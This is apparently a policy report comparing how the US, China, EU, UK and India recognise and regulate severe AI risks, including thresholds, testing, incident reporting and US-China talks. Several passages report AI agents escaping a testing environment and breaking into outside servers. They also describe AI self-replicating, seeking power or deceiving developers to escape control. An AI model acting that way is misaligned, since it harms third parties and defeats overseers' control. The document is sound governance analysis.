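Both versions agree on the rest of the passage, in which Trump said AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He was again acknowledging danger, but in terms too general to show which danger he meant. Business Standard reported that only days before, his government had moved to restrict several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, so it was willing to limit AI development by Chinese companies.

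### China: human control, development and a voice in the rules

Chinese statements have changed less. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The initiative calls for keeping AI under human control and preventing terrorists and criminal groups from misusing it. Its proposed measures are testing AI systems according to their level of risk and discussing an international body within the UN. It also demands equal rights for all countries to develop AI and opposes blocs that hold others back, an obvious reference to American limits on chip exports.

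In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and new kinds of risk. He called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In July, three days after the United States released its AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. Most of its 13 points concern infrastructure, data, open-source technology and help for poorer countries. It also covers safety, with proposals for risk assessment and for sharing information on threats.

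The fullest Chinese discussion of severe AI dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025, which the standards committee TC260 wrote under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The first edition, released a year earlier, mentioned weapons and loss of control, and the second covers both in more detail.

- **Weapons.** Models learn from material that includes the science behind nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The drafters feared that extremists could use them to acquire the knowledge and skills to make such weapons, and that existing controls would then fail.
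- **Loss of control.** The drafters did not exclude a sudden leap in AI's intelligence. A system might then obtain resources by itself, copy itself, seek power and compete with people for control. A new principle in the second edition tells developers and users to guard against loss of control that could threaten human survival and development.

This language is stronger than anything in Trump's statements, and as specific as the ministers' text at Seoul, which China did not sign. The measures are weaker than the language. The framework suggests keeping people able to intervene and grading risks by a system's intelligence and the setting and scale of its use. But it is guidance, with no penalties for developers who ignore it.

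Xi addressed AI safety again in July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes safety as one of the four pillars of his speech. Xi asked countries to "strengthen risk-awareness", pass laws, build emergency response systems, and "ensure that AI is always under human control". At the same event, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it had proposed a year earlier.

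China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described another danger in September 2026. RTL Today reports that he called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition" and warned that foreign powers could use it to threaten social order. He singled out Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model for their hacking abilities. Chen was worried about what the United States might do with AI, which gives a government reason to build its own models faster. It would therefore be misleading to contrast his article with Trump's "hoax" posts, which came out the next day, as Chinese alarm and American denial.

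At the November meeting in Shenzhen, Xi called AI and the digital economy "engines of innovation-driven growth" and offered $20 million to support regional cooperation, according to IANS. He also appealed for countries to work together on safety, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) led with that appeal. The two reports give different impressions of his priorities.

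### Does Beijing take superintelligence seriously?

Some observers think that China's leaders are worried about AI far more capable than people. They can point to the repeated demand for human control in the 2023 initiative, the 2025 framework and the 2026 speech, two of which came from Xi himself. Officials also seem to have changed their minds in response to evidence. Lee reports that Beijing at first treated Mythos as American hype, or as a pretext for denying China access, but later grew concerned that such systems could leave its telecoms and logistics networks exposed. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the two governments increasingly recognise AI safety as a strategic issue, and notes that the heads of Chinese AI companies have begun to talk publicly about preparing for artificial general intelligence.

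Others think that China mainly wants to spread AI through its economy and gain standing as a maker of global rules. In August 2025, three weeks before Framework 2.0 appeared, the State Council set a target for devices and agents that use AI to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. No Chinese statement on loss of control contains a numerical target with a deadline. Lee adds that Beijing sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead and will probably tighten rules while speeding up deployment. Xiao concedes that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for its dialogue with Washington. One would expect a government that thought superintelligence was near and dangerous to have proposals ready.

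The vocabulary is also ambiguous. In Chinese technology policy, "secure and controllable" has long meant independent of foreign suppliers, but it can also mean that the authorities can supervise a technology. Xi's phrase "always under human control" is clearer, but it applies equally well to a military drone that needs a human operator and to a superintelligence.

The two views are more compatible than they seem. The evidence best fits a government that thinks loss of control is possible but some way off, and puts economic growth first in the meantime. A measure that harmed its own interests would be better evidence of alarm, such as ordering a Chinese company to hold back a strong model until it passed a test for loss of control, but none of these statements contains one. Many of the experts who describe Chinese thinking to foreigners work at Chinese universities and have reason to present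 Beijing as a willing partner.

### The European Union: "systemic risk"

The EU's language has been the steadiest of the five, largely because lawmakers wrote it into the AI Act of 2024. The Act defines "systemic risk" as harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models that can spread widely and significantly affects the EU's market or people's health, safety, security or rights. Its explanatory text mentions weapons and cyberattack, and its wording on issues of control is identical to the Bletchley Declaration's. In July 2025 independent experts invited by the European Commission, the EU's executive, finished a code of practice for developers. The code lists four systemic risks for companies to assess, the same four dangers that governments mention most often.

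"Systemic risk" is a broader term than "catastrophic risk", so a European official who promises action on it may be thinking about discrimination or the power of large platforms.

Since 2023 the EU has become keener on AI's potential and less strict about everyday uses, but it has kept its position on severe danger. Its speeches have changed more than its legal text. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted to the European Parliament a warning by AI researchers and executives that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. In Paris in February 2025, she spoke about a plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment, but not the duties concerning systemic risk.

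### The United Kingdom: from "safety" to "security"

A week before Bletchley, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons. In the most unlikely but extreme cases, he said, humanity could lose control of AI completely. He said Britain would not rush to regulate, and his government instead set up the first AI Safety Institute. Labour came to power in July 2024 and promised legislation on the most powerful models, but had introduced none by February 2025. Its January 2025 plan for AI was mostly about growth and computing power.

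On 14 February 2025, three days after Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. They said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Some critics saw a concession to Washington after Vance mocked concern about safety. The timing supports them, but the institute kept working on severe dangers. It continued to study loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a fund for research on keeping advanced AI aligned with human intentions.

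By September 2026, when the foreign secretary addressed the Security Council, ministers were again speaking about these dangers as openly as Sunak had. Britain's position on measures has changed less. It prefers tests, openness and global standards to binding limits of its own.

### India: access and development

In April 2023 the Indian government told parliament that it was not considering a law to regulate AI's growth. That December, Prime Minister Narendra Modi still warned that AI could become the strongest tool for development in the twenty-first century but could also play a major part in destroying the century. He mentioned deepfakes and terrorists armed with AI weapons.

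India briefly adopted one of the strictest measures of any democracy. On 1 March 2024 the technology ministry advised large platforms to obtain government permission before offering undertested AI models to the public. The ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later, after start-ups and investors protested. That same month the cabinet approved a national programme that subsidises computing power for researchers and small companies.

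At the Paris summit in February 2025, which he co-chaired, Modi acknowledged that some people worry about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, but replied that only humans hold the key to their shared future. He gave more attention to jobs and to access for poorer countries. Guidelines that India published in November 2025 list loss of control among AI's risks, but their seven principles include "Innovation over Restraint" and they recommend no new law. India has therefore named the danger without giving it priority, which is consistent with the summit text it negotiated in New Delhi in February 2026.

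### Losing recognition as well as gaining it

Governments do not always recognise more danger as AI becomes more capable. Trump had talked about guardrails in May, but by September their American supporters included people he regarded as enemies, and he rejected both the danger and the people warning about it. His "hoax" posts came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when the public evidence that AI systems could act against their developers' wishes was stronger than ever.

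Governments' recognition of AI's dangers and their measures against them can change independently. India withdrew its permission rule without changing its view of the dangers, and Trump rescinded Biden's order six months before his own officials repeated some of its warnings. The opposite happened in September 2026, when the president denied the danger while his officials were preparing an incident channel with China and the White House was about to obtain safety promises from companies. Recognition of the danger declined much less in the government's work that month than in the president's words, but his words still matter because he can veto legislation and tell agencies to stop.

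How long a reversal is likely to last also depends on its cause. Most of the change between 2023 and 2025 happened because voters replaced Biden with Trump, and another election could undo it. The changes of 2026 came from one man within six months, so each of his statements is a poor predictor of the next.

They also make convergence hard to measure. If an analyst gave each government one point for each of the four dangers it acknowledges, China would score 4 from September 2025 because of Framework 2.0. The United States would score 2 for the Action Plan, 0 on the day of the "hoax" posts, and perhaps 3 for the accord, if unintended hacking counts as loss of control. The standard deviation of the two countries' scores, which is half the gap between them, would rise from 1 to 2 and then fall to 0.5. The analyst would find divergence on 14 September and convergence on 29 September, though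 nobody had learned anything new about AI in between. Yearly comparisons are safer if they ignore a leader's remarks unless later decisions support them.

The table gives the five governments' positions at the end of 2026, based on their latest substantial statements. The fourth step covers only measures that a government shares with others, and the fifth covers only outside checks that it accepts. The EU is a special case because its 27 member states share one law and have agreed to let the Commission enforce that law's rules for the most capable models.

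| Government | Names the danger | Judges it serious | Accepts a duty to act | Adopts the same measure as others | Accepts verification and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes for cyberattack and weapons; the president has denied loss of control | Mixed: "manageable" | Partly, with most of the duty left to companies | Incident channel with China, but no shared limit | No, and rejects international control |
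| China | Yes, all four | Yes in official guidance, though growth comes first | Yes | Incident channel with the US, but no shared limit | No public offer |
| European Union | Yes, all four | Yes | Yes, in law | Yes among its members | Yes among its members, not towards outsiders |
| United Kingdom | Yes, all four | Yes | Yes | Joint work on testing, but no shared binding rule | No, though it supports global standards |
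| India | Yes, including loss of control | Sometimes, and below jobs and access | Yes, through voluntary guidelines | No | No |

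## What laws and rules require

The strongest claim that governments are converging on measures as well as dangers comes from *The Essential Convergence* (2026), a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai. The group's president, Sundeep Waslekar, wrote it with his team and launched it in Geneva on 6 July 2026, the day the UN's Global Dialogue opened there. According to *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence*, a notice from ICT4Peace, which co-hosted the launch, the report finds "complementary approaches" to the most severe risks in eight jurisdictions: the United States, China, the EU, South Korea, India, the United Arab Emirates, Brazil and South Africa.

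Rules can complement each other without being alike, so the claim that they do could mean three things. Governments may name the same danger, use a similar instrument, such as a duty to report incidents, or impose the same obligation, so that one event triggers the same report by the same deadline in each country. The legal texts give good evidence that governments name the same dangers, some evidence that they use similar instruments, and very little evidence that they impose the same obligations.

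### *The Essential Convergence* and its evidence

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), reports that governments worry about the same four dangers, from cyberattack to loss of control. South Korea, China and the drafters of a US bill all use a threshold of around 10²⁶ FLOPs to single out the most powerful models, so states could agree on a range from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷. The United States, the EU, China and the United Arab Emirates all have some arrangement for testing models before release, which GCSP calls the strongest point of agreement. California, New York and China expect companies to report serious incidents quickly, and a deadline of about 72 hours could become standard.

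From this, Waslekar and his team propose a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) lists its five pillars:

1. An accord defines unacceptable uses, including AI systems that enable weapons of mass destruction or could cause an irreversible loss of control.
2. A protocol sets common standards for identifying and managing frontier risks.
3. An exchange collects reports of incidents, near misses and newly found weaknesses.
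4. An insurance facility requires strict safety standards before it covers a high-risk system.
5. A "two-key" system requires both the developer and an independent body to approve the release of the most dangerous scientific models.

Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks because it does not come from governments. The Emirati framework belongs to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. The Chinese policy on testing for extreme risks comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy. GCSP cites no safeguard from South Africa, which the Strategic Foresight Group mainly values as a large market. India has guidelines but no AI law.

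The sources also disagree about Brazil and South Korea. GCSP reports that both have passed laws, while the Strategic Foresight Group writes that both "are developing legislative approaches". GCSP is right about South Korea, whose AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. The group's wording fits Brazil better, since the Senate approved a bill in December 2024 but the lower house also had to pass it. Of the eight jurisdictions, only the EU, South Korea and China clearly have binding rules for frontier models across their whole territory. The United States has them in some states.

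### Which rules bind, and who enforces them

| Rule | Binding? | Enforcer | Highest penalty | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, with a voluntary Code of Practice as one way to comply | The European Commission's AI Office, for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
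| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | State attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No | Nobody | None | Officials finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) | In force since January 2026, with no fines for at least the first year |
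| China's Interim Measures on generative AI | Yes | The internet regulator and other agencies | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws | In force since August 2023 |

The EU could fine a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion €600 million, about 30,000 times the largest South Korean fine. In August, the AI Office also gained other powers, including those to request documents, examine models and require companies to reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission still calls technical talks with companies its "first tool of choice".

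Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the proposed delay of the EU's rules for high-risk AI to as late as December 2027 does not affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. A lack of staff could limit enforcement more than the delay. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise these models by 2030.

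The American rules could change most. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, Senate negotiators were considering whether to require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Their draft would also override state laws. None of these proposals had become law by November. If Congress passes one, it could override the duties in California and New York that bring American rules closest to Europe's.

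### Compute thresholds: 10²⁵ or 10²⁶

A developer can estimate training computation, C, with the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with 2 trillion parameters on 42 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹²) × (4.2 × 10¹³), or 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs.

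The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ and put most duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶ too, but its rules cover a system only if it is also among the most advanced and can affect people's lives, safety or rights on a large scale. In the EU, a developer therefore has special duties for a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, but it has none for that model in California, New York or South Korea.

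The Strategic Foresight Group proposes a band that begins at 10²⁶ floating-point operations of training compute, ten times the EU's threshold. If the EU adopted it, thresholds across jurisdictions would become more alike, but the EU would no longer presume that models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ pose systemic risk. The rules for those models would be laxer unless the Commission designated them one by one, as the AI Act allows.

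China's standards committee TC260 grades risk in its Framework 2.0 by a system's intelligence and by the setting and scale of its use, not by the amount of computation. GCSP also overstates China's similarity to other countries, then, when it reports that TC260 has a tier for advanced systems "near the same marker". China's binding rules apply to services offered to the public, regardless of how much computation went into them.

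Under Trump's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". Testing for hacking ability measures a danger directly, so the order could cover a small model that hacks well, which a compute threshold would miss. But the benchmark is classified, so although a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, a foreign government cannot tell whether the American threshold is stricter than its own.

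### Testing before release: who tests, and for what

Waslekar said in Geneva that all countries "prefer evaluation before deployment", according to ICT4Peace. GCSP describes a shared instinct that the four dangers "should be tested for, by someone, before a model ships". The laws differ on who should test and for which dangers.

In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Those that sign the Code of Practice must assess all four dangers, also bring in outside evaluators in most cases, and send the AI Office a report on the model by the time they release it. California requires large developers to publish their own frameworks for assessing catastrophic risk, follow them, and summarise the results when they release a model, but it does not prescribe a test. South Korea requires developers of covered systems to identify,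 assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life.

The US order invites developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", so two days would also fit the wording. The benchmark for a "covered frontier model" covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could be dangerously helpful to someone making a pathogen and still not qualify. The Senate negotiators have different priorities. Ted Cruz, one of the three senators leading the talks, wrote that he was working on biological and nuclear threats.

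For now, the American review exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* after officials met technology companies on 4 August. Officials shared the details only with companies, and CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished five weeks later.

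China has the strictest requirements for public release, but they were designed largely for dangers other than hacking, and a model that is expert at hacking could easily meet them. A provider whose service could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before opening it to the public. A technical document that TC260 issued in 2024, which became the basis of a national standard, sets out how providers should test. They need at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, many of them about political content, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. They also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of those put to it.

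Governments therefore agree on testing before release only as a general approach. The EU requires companies that follow its code to test for all four dangers, the US government asks for access to check for one of them, and China mainly checks what a model will write.

### Reporting incidents: the first European cases

California requires companies to report "critical safety incidents". Theft of a model's weights (its parameters) and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury, a condition missing from GCSP's description of the law. The other two kinds of incident are harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) and a model deceiving its developer to escape control in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Companies have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or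 serious injury.

The EU AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets deadlines of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, infrastructure, rights, property and the environment but does not mention cybersecurity breaches, so a developer that has not signed the code might argue that it need not report a breach that did little damage.

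Even signatories have trouble telling what they must report. OpenAI filed a report that the Act may not have required, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026). The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems" (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it must be reported.

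The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission's Henna Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. These concerned the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that had gained access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the requests as the law's first real test. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, while legal experts disputed whether the Act applied.

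Part of the dispute is probably about timing. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment. If the exclusion applies, the EU's reporting duty does not cover one of the clearest recent cases of AI systems acting without permission.

### The power to stop a release

On paper, the EU and China have the clearest powers. On 11 September, after OpenAI's incidents, a Commission spokesman said that "in extreme cases" the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The EU does not approve models in advance, so it would normally act after a release. China can keep an unregistered service from the public and suspend one that breaks the rules. South Korea's science minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but a company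 that ignores the order risks only the small fine.

California's law does not grant the power to block a model. New York's legislature originally passed a bill that forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's, and the revised version dropped the ban.

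The US executive order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, but in 2026 the United States used a law written for another purpose to stop a release. In June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company took both offline (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a security review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). In late June OpenAI, at the government's request, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, and officials approved access case by case.

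These cases make the word "voluntary" doubtful. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the order voluntary in form but points to the substantial machinery behind it. According to 高's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026), Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, went further and described a "soft compliance" system in which companies have no real room to refuse once the White House sees a security risk. A comparison of legal texts alone would therefore understate American control over frontier models. Five Democratic senators objected that companies need clear, public rules instead of changing instructions. This is also a problem for other governments, which cannot align their rules with decisions that Washington makes one company at a time.

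The Senate draft would turn this practice into law. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could appeal to a federal court. Stan reports that negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests.

### One model and one incident under six sets of rules

Suppose a large American developer has trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. The developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice, meets the South Korean criteria and offers the model in every jurisdiction in the table, including China, where the leading American developers do not actually offer theirs. On 1 December 2026 it learns that the model, while doing a routine job for a customer, broke into another company's servers without being told to and copied some data. Nobody was hurt, and the damage is far below $1 billion.

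The developer had different duties before the incident. Its model is at 50 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs, so it had to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it would. It also had to publish a safety framework in California, report its risk management to the South Korean ministry and register in China. It could have offered the model to the US federal government for review if the NSA judged the model capable enough at hacking.

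| Jurisdiction | Who receives a report of the incident | By when |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 6 December, under the code's five-day limit for serious breaches |
| California | Probably nobody. The Office of Emergency Services, if the model deceived its developer in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk | 16 December, if the duty applies |
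| New York | Nobody yet. From January 2027, the new state office, if the incident is grave enough | Within 72 hours, from January |
| US federal government | Nobody under the executive order | No deadline |
| South Korea | The science ministry oversees the developer's system for handling incidents | The Act sets no deadline for reporting a single incident |
| China | The provincial internet regulator, if a network in China suffered a sufficiently grave breach. The duty falls on the network's operator | Four hours for most operators, one hour for critical infrastructure |

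China has the shortest reporting deadline, but it comes from general rules on cybersecurity incidents, which took effect in November 2025 and would normally require the hacked company to report. China's generative AI measures require a provider to report illegal content and users who break the law, but they do not address a model that breaks the law by itself.

If the servers belonged to a hospital and a patient died because of the break-in, California's duty to report would clearly apply. The developer would have 15 days, or 24 hours if other patients were in imminent danger. In the EU, the developer would have ten days to report the death but still only five to report the breach, and that five-day limit could drop to two if the break-in seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital. The US executive order would still not require a report.

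If the break-in had happened during testing, before the model's release, it would be unclear whether the EU's reporting duty applied. China's generative AI measures would not apply, because they exclude systems not yet offered to the public. California's law does not depend on release, but the company would have to report only if someone was hurt or the model deceived its developer in the way described.

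### Same danger, similar instrument, same obligation

| Measure | Same danger? | Similar instrument? | Same obligation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Mostly, since the laws aim at severe or large-scale harm | EU, California, New York, South Korea | Nearly, in California and New York |
| Testing before release | Only in part: all four dangers in the EU, hacking in the US order, mostly forbidden content in China | EU, China and South Korea, with a voluntary version in the US | No |
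| Incident reporting | Only in part: hacking without injury counts under the EU code but usually not in California | EU, California and New York, with general cybersecurity rules in China | No |
| Power to stop a release | No: illegal content in China, systemic risk in the EU, national security in the US | EU, China and South Korea, with export controls in the US | No |

The Strategic Foresight Group is right that similar instruments have spread across very different political systems, and it does not claim that the rules are uniform. Founding Fuel reports that the group concluded AI safety governance is becoming "increasingly multipolar". GCSP's article goes further, treating a shared type of rule as evidence of agreement on what the rule should achieve. Siddiqui and colleagues found that American and Chinese documents from 2024 overlapped more on risks than on approaches to governance.

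California and New York come closest to a shared obligation, because one state copied from the other. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, reportedly wants states such as California, New York and Illinois to pass similar laws, so that Congress could then adopt the common version for the whole country. But these states share a constitution, courts and most of the companies concerned, so their example is weak evidence that Washington and Beijing could converge in the same way.

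### Could national rules do without a treaty?

Supporters of the compact reply that countries need compatible rules more than identical ones. Greminger (2026), the director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argued at the launch that shared perceptions of a threat may be enough for rivals to cooperate, and praised "a rather light form of regulation". If regulators used the same definitions, a developer could write one incident report and send it to all of them. California's law already allows something similar within the United States, since the state can accept reports made under a federal law at least as strict as its own.

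Costa Rica made the most concrete proposal at the Geneva Dialogue. According to a United Nations transcript, it called for "minimal viable interoperability", meaning shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports, before the 2027 session. Regulators could later recognise each other's tests and audits. A developer would then save money by passing one good test, and regulators could compare results while keeping their own laws.

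Countries without frontier developers could set safety conditions for any AI system sold in their market or bought by their public services, an approach the Strategic Foresight Group calls demand-side governance. A developer that wanted customers in Brazil and South Africa would have to meet their conditions, wherever it trained its models. This could work well for dangers that arise when people use a product, but it works less well if a country's market is too small for a developer to mind losing, or if people can download the model from abroad.

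National rules also leave gaps that compatible reporting forms will not fill. The EU AI Act exempts military and national security uses, and China's generative AI measures do not cover systems that a company uses only internally. No regulator can inspect a laboratory in a rival country. GCSP argues that aviation and nuclear power set up reporting without waiting for treaties. But states built the international parts of those systems on conventions, including the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which they adopted after Chernobyl.

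*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of earlier proposals, argues for a treaty that would set a compute threshold above which developers face mandatory audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. Such a treaty would reach the fifth step of agreement (verification and enforcement) and require the United States to accept the international control that Trump rejected in September.

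Governments disagree partly over which danger matters most. Those that mainly fear terrorists using a commercial model could prevent much of the harm with national tests and quick warnings. Rules for products on the market will not help those that fear a rival will lose control of a model inside its own laboratory. The compact's two-key system addresses part of this problem, but none of the six sets of rules gives an independent international body a veto over a release. Even the EU, which has the most developed rules, does not seem to consider them sufficient. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in late November that Brussels was considering a global AI deal now that the US midterm elections were over.

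## The record of US-China talks on AI

A government risks more in talks with a rival than in a speech, because the rival can hold it to what it agrees to. Since November 2023, the United States and China have agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, that their officials should hold a dialogue on AI, and that each government should have a channel for reporting AI incidents to the other. In November 2026, Bessent reported a broader principle on military decisions. Neither government has agreed to limit the models its companies may build or to let the other inspect those models.

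| Meeting | Who led on AI | What the two sides agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Biden and Xi | Advanced AI brings risks that need attention |
| Geneva, May 2024 | US national security officials and Chinese diplomats | To keep talking |
| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | To start a government dialogue on AI |
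| New York, September 2026 | Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng | To meet again |
| Washington, September 2026 | Trump and Xi | To set up the dialogue formally and open an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Humans should take part in major military decisions, according to Bessent |

### Woodside and Geneva: different delegations, different purposes

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Both noted the need to address the risks of advanced AI and make it safer, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). This acknowledgment led to the two governments' first talks devoted to AI, which officials held in Geneva on 14 May 2024, but it did not commit either country to a particular measure.

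Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. The White House listed six bodies in the Chinese delegation, including the foreign, science and industry ministries and the internet regulator. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the delegation, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

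Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, pointed out that China could have chosen its arms control diplomats, who handle international negotiations on AI. Its choice of other officials suggested that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington, much like earlier talks on climate change, while the Americans seemed to want a specialised discussion of AI's dangers.

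In their separate summaries, the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". But according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*, the Americans also complained about China's "misuse of AI", and the Chinese protested against American "restrictions and pressure". Geopolitechs took the American complaint to be about surveillance, disinformation and human rights, and the Chinese one to include limits on chip exports. China also wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI rules, while the Americans spoke only of building a global consensus and avoided the words "rules" and "standards".

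Experts outside government also had different concerns. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, American experts doubted that China took catastrophic risks seriously, while most Chinese experts were more concerned about their country's right to develop AI. Some Chinese experts thought China's rules were already stricter than America's. The newsletter added that China's government and companies had little confidence in Washington's will or ability to regulate AI.

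### Why there was no second meeting

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) attribute the poor result to a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials, which let the conversation drift into politics and trade. This only partly explains the result. Three of the six Chinese bodies deal with technology, and both American leaders held national security posts. The two sides also wanted different things from the meeting, and sending more engineers would not have changed that.

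A mismatch does not explain why the talks stopped, either. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* refers to an agreement to hold a second round, but the governments did not meet again on AI at that level for more than two years. Asia Society reports that neither the Geneva channel nor Center's post continued after the change of administration in January 2025. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said he had urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue but they "didn't seem particularly interested". The transition cannot be the whole reason, because Biden's officials had eight months after Geneva to arrange another round.

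### The statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi went further in Lima in November 2024, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also agreed on a "prudent and responsible" approach to military AI. Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary included the same point about nuclear weapons. US national security adviser Jake Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made the nuclear statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

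The matching summaries make this stronger evidence of agreement than the Geneva talks, where each government mainly reported its own complaints. But the principle covers only the final decision to use a nuclear weapon, so both countries can still use AI to detect missiles or advise the people who decide. It also includes no way to check compliance.

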